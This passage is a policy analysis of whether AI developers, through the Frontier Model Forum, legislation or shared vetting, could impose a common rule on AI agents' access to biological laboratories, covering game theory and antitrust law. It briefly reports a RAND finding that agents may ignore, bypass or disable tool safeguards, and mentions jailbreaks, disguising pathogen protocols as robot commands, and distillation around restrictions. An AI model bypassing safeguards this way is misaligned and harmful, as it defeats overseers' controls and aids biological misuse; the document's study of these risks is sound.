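A common rule should be easier to agree on in AI than in DNA synthesis. SecureBio's tests covered models from ten developers, which could perhaps coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, while there are hundreds of DNA suppliers. But this advantage doesn't apply to open-weight models, because any company with enough computers can offer them.

Another company can also copy such a model's released weights for almost nothing, whereas a DNA factory is much harder to copy. Hovde and colleagues argue that the need to manufacture at scale has kept newcomers out of the bulk DNA market more than the cost of screening has.

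DNA customers can barely tell a careful supplier from a careless one, since both deliver the same molecule. A careful company can advertise its checks, as Twist Bioscience does in *Guiding Principles and Business Ethics*, but screening doesn't make the DNA work better. AI customers, however, notice a restriction as soon as the model refuses a request. They may also notice that the restricted model is better at everything else, which gives its developer a way to keep them.

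Hovde and colleagues find that screening has little effect on which suppliers succeed in specialised DNA markets, where companies compete on their ability to make long or difficult sequences. Bulk suppliers compete more on price. An AI developer with a clearly better model is like a specialised supplier and can probably impose a moderate restriction without losing many customers. If its rivals are only a few months behind, it is closer to a bulk supplier, and customers have less reason to accept the checks.

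AI differs most from DNA synthesis in that people can download a substitute for a restricted model. The nearest equivalent for DNA is a benchtop machine that makes it in the customer's own laboratory. NSCEB (2024) warned that these machines could make screening easier to bypass. But a customer still has to buy the machine, and its manufacturer can build in checks, while an open-weight model has no such checkpoint.

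Voluntary restrictions on AI are therefore likely to be less effective against hostile users than DNA screening has been, even if careful developers maintain them for just as long. This also gives AI developers a reason to support DNA screening, which works whichever model a customer uses. But a DNA supplier cannot check experiments on material a laboratory already has, so restricting AI agents' access to laboratories could still prevent some misuse that DNA screening would miss.

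## Could the Frontier Model Forum hold developers to a common rule?

DNA suppliers formed a consortium to agree on screening. If AI developers wanted to agree on a common minimum restriction for laboratory connections, the Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious place to negotiate it. Competitors already use it to exchange sensitive information about biological risks. But the Forum has set no such minimum, has no published power to enforce one, and doesn't include most of the permissive developers. In its current form, it could help willing developers coordinate but couldn't restrain an unwilling one.

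### Who belongs and who decides

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June, lists the same six members. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which are six of the ten developers whose models SecureBio tested on hazardous biology prompts, are not members.

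Each member company has one representative on the board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. That would pay for working groups and reports, but probably not for auditing how six large companies run their models.

The Forum is a US non-profit with the tax status of a business association. It is funded by members' fees and does not lobby. At its founding, it planned an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, according to its *Our purpose*. Its *Our mission* describes only an executive director and a board of member representatives. Any decision to punish a member would therefore probably fall to that member's competitors and the member itself.

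The Frontier Model Forum could add a rule on AI agents' access to laboratories to its entry requirements. A 2024 version of its *Membership* requires firms to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a launch, and to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. It is unclear whether the Forum can expel a member that stops meeting these requirements.

The Forum's definition of a frontier model is broad enough that some of the missing developers could meet it. A model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, so models from DeepSeek or Moonshot might well qualify. These developers would find the Forum's safety requirements harder to meet, and they would also have to want to join.

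### What members have agreed about biology

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons. By February 2026, they had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

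This would help with some of the problems a laboratory rule would face. A developer that discovered a way to disguise a dangerous protocol as ordinary robot commands could warn the others. It is less clear that the developer could warn them about a customer it had turned away, because the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A scientist's use of a paid account for worrying virus research might not fit that definition. Anthropic alerted other companies to the misuse it found in 2026, but it is not known whether it did so through the Forum.

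The agreement is also voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority what went wrong within a set time. The Forum is not an authority, so its agreement gives no one the right to demand that a company explain a failed safeguard.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have moved closer to agreeing on when safeguards should begin. The Forum says its May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds reflects an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. A laboratory rule would need a shared threshold like this, since otherwise each developer could decide that its own model was not yet capable enough for the rule to apply. But the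 brief gives only initial guidance on how to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) lists possible safeguards. Of these, only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appeared in every member's safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will manage severe risks. The Forum classed identity checks, and controls on how a model works with specialised biological software, as experimental or proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun vetting customers for their strongest biology models, so practice can change without a Forum rule.

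The same list includes licences and safety audits for cloud labs, though the Forum warns that illicit users may look for unregulated platforms or build their own. It also concedes that developers' safeguards may become obsolete if others train equally capable models without safeguards. The Forum describes the list as an overview, not a set of requirements.

The Forum is also funding a study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, of whether AI helps novices complete a multi-step laboratory procedure. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, one group has a leading AI model and the other has only the internet. Independent biosafety and national-security experts review the findings before any publication. The Forum's list of publications includes no results from this study. The Active Site trial of novices had a similar design, but it is unclear whether they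 are the same study.

### What the July 2026 brief leaves open

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to proposing a connection restriction in its July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools, which suggests that safeguards for higher-risk workflows "could include access restrictions, additional authorization layers, logging, and human review". Logging would disrupt laboratories the least, because it records what an agent did without making anyone wait. It would also let an auditor check whether a customer had followed the other rules.

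The Forum draws on a RAND experiment with safeguards built into individual biological tools. It concludes that such safeguards are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. Protection may therefore have to cover the model, the software that turns it into an agent, the tool and the computers they run on. Agents might also rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open-source code. Both findings concern software, but they suggest that a safety limit in an instrument's driver would be a weak substitute for controls at the developer and the laboratory.

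The brief doesn't define a higher-risk workflow. The Forum asks developers "at a minimum" only to consider how mature the biological tool is and how the AI system behaves, which they could do without changing anything. The brief sets no deadline, no method of checking compliance and no penalty. It also deals mainly with software tools and mentions cloud labs only in passing.

Its four safeguards are also too vague to hold developers to the same standard. In the Boston protein project, "human review" could have meant approving every recipe or only three protocols. On the earlier estimates, two developers could both follow the brief while one's customers spent 100 times as long on approvals as the other's, and a start-up would naturally prefer the developer with quicker approvals. A common minimum standard would have to specify what triggers a review, such as new DNA or a hazardous organism,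 who does the review, and what records they keep. The Forum calls the brief preliminary and asks for further work on standards, so it may still add these details.

### Why each developer might wait for the other

A simple game shows what such a rule would have to achieve. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrict laboratory connections. If both do, each gains a safety benefit s, because an attack and the lawsuits and emergency laws that would follow it become less likely. Restricting takes staff time and inconveniences customers, a loss of k to each developer that does it. If only one restricts, customers worth m move to the other. Assume for now that every hostile user moves too, so one developer acting alone makes nobody safer.

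The table uses illustrative values of s = 2 and k = 1. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma (m = 3) | Assurance game (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Restrict | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Restrict | Stay permissive | −4, 3 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| Stay permissive | Restrict | 3, −4 | 0.5, −1.5 |
| Stay permissive | Stay permissive | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

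When m is 3, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B restricts, A gets 3 by staying permissive and only 1 by restricting. If B stays permissive, A gets 0 by doing the same and loses 4 by restricting. A therefore stays permissive whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had restricted.

When m is 0.5, they are in an assurance game. A still stays permissive if B does, but if B restricts, A gets 1 by restricting and only 0.5 by staying permissive. The result depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, restricting is the better choice when:

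p × s > k + m

In the assurance game, A does better by restricting only if it is more than 75% confident that B will restrict too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's confidence would have to exceed 200%, so A does better by not restricting even if it is certain that B will restrict.

**Information sharing** can change s, the value members place on a joint restriction. If they saw strong evidence that laboratory agents help novices make weapons, s might rise from 2 to 3. In the assurance game, each developer would then need to be 50% confident that the other would restrict, down from 75%. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would match B's restriction only if s rose above 4. It would also help in the assurance game if members told each other their plans and believed each other.

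**Verification** can be enough in the assurance game, because A only needs to know that B restricts. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A would stay permissive even after confirming that B had restricted. Verification becomes useful if the developers face the same choice every month and each restricts only while the other does. A developer that cheats then gains 2 a month until its rival notices and stops restricting, after which it is worse off by 1 a month. This cancels the gain in two months if the rival took one month to notice, and in a year if it took six.

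Penalties matter most in the prisoner's dilemma. If the expected penalty for breaking the agreement is more than 2, a developer does better to restrict if its rival also restricts, and the game becomes an assurance game. A body that caught only half of all breaches would need a penalty above 4 to have the same effect.

The Forum can help its members share information, but it appears to have no way to verify their conduct or penalize them for breaking a rule. It is therefore much better suited to an assurance game, in which each developer would follow the rule if it expected the others to, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by breaking the rule whatever the others did.

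Verification might be the easiest of these gaps to fill. The Forum has begun to develop a common measure for cybersecurity, which it describes in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The measure rates a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily someone could find and use it. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. A biology version could help members compare safeguards, but someone would still have to check that each developer used them.

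Outside auditors could check whether developers follow the rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that competing developers test each other's models before release. Testers could also pose as customers and ask an agent to operate a simulated laboratory, much as researchers have tested DNA suppliers by placing orders the suppliers should have refused. This would show whether the developer asked for verification or approval, but it would be less likely to catch customers who connect a laboratory with their own code.

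### What developers' own frameworks suggest

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because some safeguards do much less good unless they are widespread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised these clauses since. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy does not commit the company to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

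These clauses are weak evidence that the developers are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In either game, a developer would want to be free to relax its safeguards if a rival were permissive. The games differ in what a developer does when its rivals are careful. All three companies imply that they would be careful too, but a company that intended to undercut its rivals would have good reason to write the same thing.

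Anthropic's plan to keep its safeguards against biological weapons whatever other developers do doesn't fit either game. The plan makes sense if, contrary to the earlier assumption, restricting alone reduces risk. If restricting alone brings a developer a benefit u, it will restrict even against a permissive rival when u > k + m. With k = 1 and m = 0.5, u must exceed 1.5.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). SecureBio's results give some reason to doubt this, because the Meta model it tested, the older Llama 3.3 70B, refused fewer than 30% of hazardous prompts. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has also rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta has one of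 the six seats on the Forum's board, so a rule that needed every member's consent might fail.

None of the three frameworks' clauses specifically covers laboratory connections. For these connections, m is probably small for the largest developers. Firms that let agents run experiments are likely to bring in little of OpenAI's or Google's revenue, while an attack traced to either developer's models could threaten its whole business. These companies are therefore more likely to be in an assurance game. A smaller developer that hopes to attract science customers might gain more from staying permissive and so be in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, the larger developers' assurances would not change its decision, but a penalty might.

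### What a Forum rule could cover

A rule that all six members followed would cover most of the developers an honest customer is likely to switch to. Lisk's estimates from OpenRouter suggest that customers who leave one closed model mostly move to another closed model. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all required the same check, xAI would be the main closed alternative. The agreement would greatly reduce m, which would make each member less afraid to restrict access.

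Under a Forum rule, hostile users could still choose from many models made by non-members. One of these, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, answered almost all of SecureBio's hazardous prompts. The rule would therefore do more to protect careful developers from losing customers than to keep dangerous help from a determined attacker. It could still stop people who know only the best-known models, or who lack the skill to set up an agent with another one.

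The Forum's rule would reach further if it applied to hosting as well as development. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run other companies' models for their cloud customers. They could agree to require the common check before any model they host, whoever developed it, may operate a laboratory. A drug company that switched from Claude to an open-weight model on the same cloud would then face the same requirement. The cloud companies would need a way to recognise laboratory use without reading confidential data, perhaps by asking customers to declare it and auditing a sample. Their agreement could not cover the dozens of smaller hosts, or laboratories that run models on their own computers.

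Members also release open-weight models. Once OpenAI has published one, such as GPT-oss 120B, it cannot require approval for later uses of the model. For such models, a Forum rule could only require tests before release, including whether the model can run a laboratory. If a model did too well on these tests, members would have to agree to withhold its weights, which would cost a company like Meta far more than checking a few hundred laboratory customers.

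A workable first rule would probably cover only hosted models. It could require members to verify customers who connect agents to biological laboratories, keep logs, and demand approval for new DNA or hazardous organisms. The rule would be a small burden for most laboratories, and members could adopt it without first persuading outsiders to join, if competition law allowed it.

Three of the Forum's founders are planning a separate body with a stronger role. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies have looked to FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, as a model. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight,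 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The new authority would set benchmarks for the safety promises its founders have made and might test models itself. It would also accredit auditors, according to a report relayed in Chinese by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its membership was undecided, and the planners did not expect its first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers. It is unclear whether the authority has launched or whether it would deal with AI agents' connections to laboratories.

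A voluntary authority would lack FINRA's power to enforce its rulings. FINRA can fine a broker or bar it from the industry, and US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so they can't avoid its penalties by leaving. An AI developer that disliked a ruling from the Forum or the new authority could resign and keep selling the same model.

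## Does competition law allow a common rule, and could legislation replace it?

Competition law probably lets AI developers warn each other about biological misuse and publish a technical standard for laboratory connections. It is less clear whether they could agree to impose the same checks on every customer, and an agreement to turn away particular customers would carry the most legal risk. A statute requiring the checks would avoid most of this risk, because each developer would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. But the main AI laws so far require developers to plan for severe risks and do not require them to restrict agents' access to laboratories.

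### Why a joint refusal is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to keep agents away from laboratory equipment has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to do this, their customers can no longer get better terms by threatening to leave for a rival. A start-up that lost business as a result could sue for three times its losses.

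Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, where the party suing must show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The companies can answer that it also helped competition. If they succeed, the party suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much.

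An agreement not to deal with someone, known as a group boycott, can fall under either approach. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the shop showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. A start-up that every leading AI developer turned away might find no equivalent model, whereas a stationer can usually buy paper from another wholesaler.

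If open-weight models are good substitutes for developers' own models, the developers have less market power and a stronger defence in court, but their restriction is also less useful for safety.

A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court explained that automatic condemnation is generally reserved for cases where powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. A check that every laboratory has to pass doesn't fit that description, though it would come closer if the developers exempted themselves. Anthropic has begun to develop drugs, so a joint rule that stopped drug start-ups from using agents while Anthropic's own scientists kept using them might look like an attempt to hold back competitors.

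### Can developers plead safety?

*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) makes it difficult to defend the agreement on the ground that it prevents attacks. The society forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because, under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Developers therefore couldn't win just by arguing that competition for laboratory customers makes weapons easier to build.

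Developers would do better to argue that the agreement gives customers more choice. Suppose each developer, worried about misuse, withholds advanced biology capabilities from almost everyone, and a shared customer check makes them all willing to sell. Drug companies would then have more suppliers. This argument works for a check but not for a ban, which only reduces what customers can buy.

The way developers write a common rule also affects their antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had raised safety concerns about plastic, but the Supreme Court refused to protect the largest of them from antitrust liability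 for the way it had influenced the vote. A laboratory standard written only by large developers would invite the same suspicion. Cloud labs, instrument makers and smaller developers should have real influence over the standard, and it should be based on test results that outsiders can examine.

Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation these cases allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that public-safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason. Its authors helped shape a bill that would exempt such cooperation, so they have an interest in current law looking inadequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, and several thought existing law could deal with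 genuine safety cooperation. One expert, citing the engineers' case, doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all.

### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. But an agreement is lawful if the companies can prove that it meets four conditions:

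- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

A ban on all laboratory connections would probably fail the third condition, because it would stop QuEra from tuning lasers and would not make biological attacks harder. Requiring approval for new DNA or hazardous organisms would have a better chance of meeting that condition. The fourth condition would be easier to meet if developers still competed on price, quality and how quickly they handled approvals.

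European law may be more open than US law to benefits outside the market. In 1999, the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it would benefit the environment. Developers could argue that preventing attacks is a similar benefit, but they would need evidence that the restriction prevents attacks instead of driving attackers to another provider.

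### Four arrangements, from safer to riskier

| Arrangement | Example for laboratories | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Warning rivals that users are disguising a pathogen protocol as routine robot commands | Prices, customer lists or launch plans slipping into the exchange |
| Publishing a technical standard | A common format for logs and approval requests, which any developer may use | A few companies writing it to exclude others |
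| Agreeing minimum checks | Every member verifies a biological laboratory before connecting it | Developers no longer compete by offering easier access |
| Jointly refusing named customers | No member will serve a particular start-up | A group boycott |

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this statement is a useful guide for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models but doesn't settle harder cases. It considers discussions of deployment conditions and technical standards legally riskier, because these affect how companies design their products.

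A standard carries more risk under competition law when companies have to follow it. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody is obliged to comply. A common floor would oblige participating companies to comply, so they couldn't rely on that assurance.

The difference between sharing information and boycotting a customer depends on whether each company makes its own decision. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how an operator got round a ban, and OpenAI investigates and decides for itself what to do, the exchange is fairly safe legally. If each has promised to cut off anyone the other bans, the legal risk is much greater, even though the customer may end up in the same position.

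Uncertainty may already be holding back the safer kinds of cooperation. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's director testified that its members had been conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security acknowledges that rivalry between the companies may be part of the reason.

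### US guidance since December 2024

From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on how they assessed collaborations between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the document was no longer a reliable guide for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that the agencies offered no interim framework, and quotes a dissenting commissioner's warning that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

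On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, proposed safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare suggests a more modest step, which is for the agencies to confirm that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies do not appear to have issued a draft or replacement by late November.

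Developers can instead describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. The department answers in a business review letter, a process it relaunched on 8 July 2026. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that less than a month later, the department withdrew a letter it had given a company in 1987. Getting a letter often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat but acceptable for a permanent rule on laboratories. A letter wouldn't stop a start-up or a state from suing, though Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive.

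Officials have shown little enthusiasm for anything stronger. Mondaq quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. A specific proposal to verify biological laboratories would be a good test of that offer.

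### The exemption before Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would go further than guidance. It would let companies exchange information about several risks, including AI that could "substantially facilitate" the development of a biological weapon. Companies could also agree to limit the release, deployment or use of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill seems to cover an agreement to restrict agents' use of laboratories.

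The bill wouldn't require the department's approval, but companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. A developer with its own drug programme might struggle to prove this if the agreement also held back competing start-ups. The clause on sharing information doesn't permit boycotts, but the clause on agreements has no such limit, so it is unclear whether developers could use it to refuse named customers.

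The Attorney General could also stop an agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by moving activity to permissive providers. In the earlier worked example, a restriction increased total risk if more than 44% of the activity moved. A court would have to make the same calculation with equally poor data. Developers would be wise to measure where blocked users go before relying on the exemption.

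Science firms might object to the bill's secrecy. The public could not obtain the notices through freedom-of-information requests, so a start-up might not learn that the rule excluding it came from an agreement. Publishing the proposed restriction, without the technical details of the threat, would let affected firms respond.

The bill's chances are uncertain. It was introduced on 23 July and went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* shows no later step. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether that provision survives. AI companies have since asked for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown of development, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls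 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Being associated with that request may hurt the narrower case for laboratory checks, which would affect far fewer customers and leave developers free to improve their models.

### What AI laws already require

| Law or code | Main duties for the most capable models | Limit on laboratory connections |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | None specified |
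| EU code of practice | Adopt a safety framework and suitable safeguards | None specified, though vetted access is a suggested safeguard |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | None specified |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not established | Not established |

The EU rules require more than a published plan, because a developer must reduce the risks it finds. Developers can show compliance with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they should consider a model's access to tools when they assess risk. The code's examples of safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users. EU regulators could therefore decide that a developer needs some control on its AI agents' access to biological laboratories, but the developer would normally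 choose the control.

SB 53 could support a common minimum standard less directly. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a laboratory check into their frameworks, each would have some assurance that the other would apply it, without any agreement between them. This would help in the assurance game described earlier, where each developer restricts access only if it is confident that its rival will too. But a developer can revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and one with valuable laboratory customers might accept the fine.

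State laws may also be fragile. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### Where a mandate would stop

Congress could require any company that offers AI agents to US customers to verify biological laboratories before connecting agents to them. The requirement would cover xAI and Meta as well as developers that want a common rule. It could also cover foreign developers that sell access in the United States and cloud companies that host other developers' models, including Chinese models. Developers could lobby for the law together, because US law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for a law that would burden their competitors.

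Such a law would do little about a foreign host serving foreign customers, and almost nothing about someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model. Congress could forbid US developers to release certain weights but could not recall existing copies. Mandatory DNA screening in the EU would have the same weakness and stop only 35% of attacks, according to RAND's model. Moving to another AI model is easier than importing DNA, so a mandate on AI developers alone might stop even fewer.

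A law could reach some of these users by requiring cloud labs to verify customers and review orders involving new DNA or hazardous organisms. These checks would apply whether Claude or a downloaded model had placed the order. They would not cover a private laboratory that ran its own equipment, or a cloud lab in a country without a similar law.

Restricting the best US models may also delay permissive ones. Just Security reports a White House official's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models that matched or beat Opus 5 on the question about saponin. Limiting Fable to vetted customers might have slowed the distillation. But if several developers have comparable models, Moonshot needs access to only one, so the delay depends much more on a common rule than on one developer's restrictions.

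A mandate would treat competing developers alike but would still burden small science firms more than large ones. Congress could reduce that burden by exempting work with no biological hazard and letting a cloud lab's check replace a separate one by the AI developer.

### Matching the check to the risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, offers a way to decide how much checking is necessary. It sorts biological AI tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. The lowest level needs no checks. At the other three, checks are lighter for people who use the tool through an API than for those who download it, because the API's host can monitor use and keep safeguards in place.

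| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

In the lightest check, the developer confirms a user's email address or phone number and their affiliation with a relevant institution. To confirm that the user has a reason to use the tool, the developer needs stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government document, and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

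The framework covers software-only tools, and Carter and Butchello warn that tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight. Developers could still adapt its levels to laboratory connections. Laser tuning and dye tests might need no check. Making a harmless protein from an approved list of ingredients might require only confirmation of the user's institution, while designing new viral proteins would require a project review. A start-up would then face the expensive application only when its work justified it.

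Carter and Butchello also found problems that cheaper paperwork wouldn't solve. Measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions, so several experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria. Others pointed out that foreign users might distrust a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they disclosed their research.

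### Could one approval work with several developers?

No scheme appears to let a science firm pass one check and use the result with several AI developers. A single check should be able to cover much of the process, because OpenAI and Anthropic both need to know who the customer is and whether its research is legitimate. The outside vetting body suggested earlier could confirm those facts once. Each developer would still set its own terms on matters such as data retention and commercial use.

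Sharing the check would change the effect of mistakes as well as the cost. Suppose each vetting process wrongly refuses 5% of honest firms and wrongly approves 10% of hostile applicants, each applicant can try three developers, and the developers' errors are independent.

| Vetting system | Honest firm refused everywhere | Hostile applicant approved somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate checks | 0.01% | 27% |
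| One shared check | 5% | 10% |
| One shared check with an independent appeal | 0.25% | 19% |

A shared check makes it harder for a hostile applicant to gain access by trying one developer after another, but one mistake can shut an honest firm out of every model. Allowing appeals prevents most of those exclusions while still stopping more hostile applicants than separate checks do. The differences between shared and separate checks would be smaller if developers tended to make the same mistakes.

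An appeal would also help with competition law, since a firm is most likely to bring a boycott claim if it is excluded from all the leading models without a hearing. The safest arrangement legally would be for the outside body to report facts and each developer to decide for itself. But an applicant who failed could then look for a developer that ignored the result. A statute could prevent this by requiring every developer it covers to obtain the approval before connecting a biological laboratory.

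Two Anthropic projects could provide a starting point. The company is working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists, but it hasn't said how many people have enrolled, how the government assesses them or whether other developers could use the results. Its separate subscription plan for academic and non-profit scientists shows how a group could share one approval. Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. This is much simpler than checking each person, but it relies on the head's judgement and would need stronger controls for dangerous work.

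The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab involves three competing developers. According to the Hindustan Times, the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and aims to provide trusted access to its models. The lab's stated aims are to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It is unclear whether the lab will vet outside customers. If it did, OpenAI and Anthropic could be providing up to two-thirds of the funding for a body that vets their own customers, some of which compete with them. The government would then need to control the criteria and appeals.

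A small trial could begin with the scientists already in Anthropic's US programme. With their consent, the government could confirm their status to OpenAI and Google. Each company would still decide whether to grant access, but would not repeat the identity and institution checks. The trial would show how much time a shared approval saves. A European start-up would benefit only if the programme accepted foreign firms or the US government recognised another country's checks.
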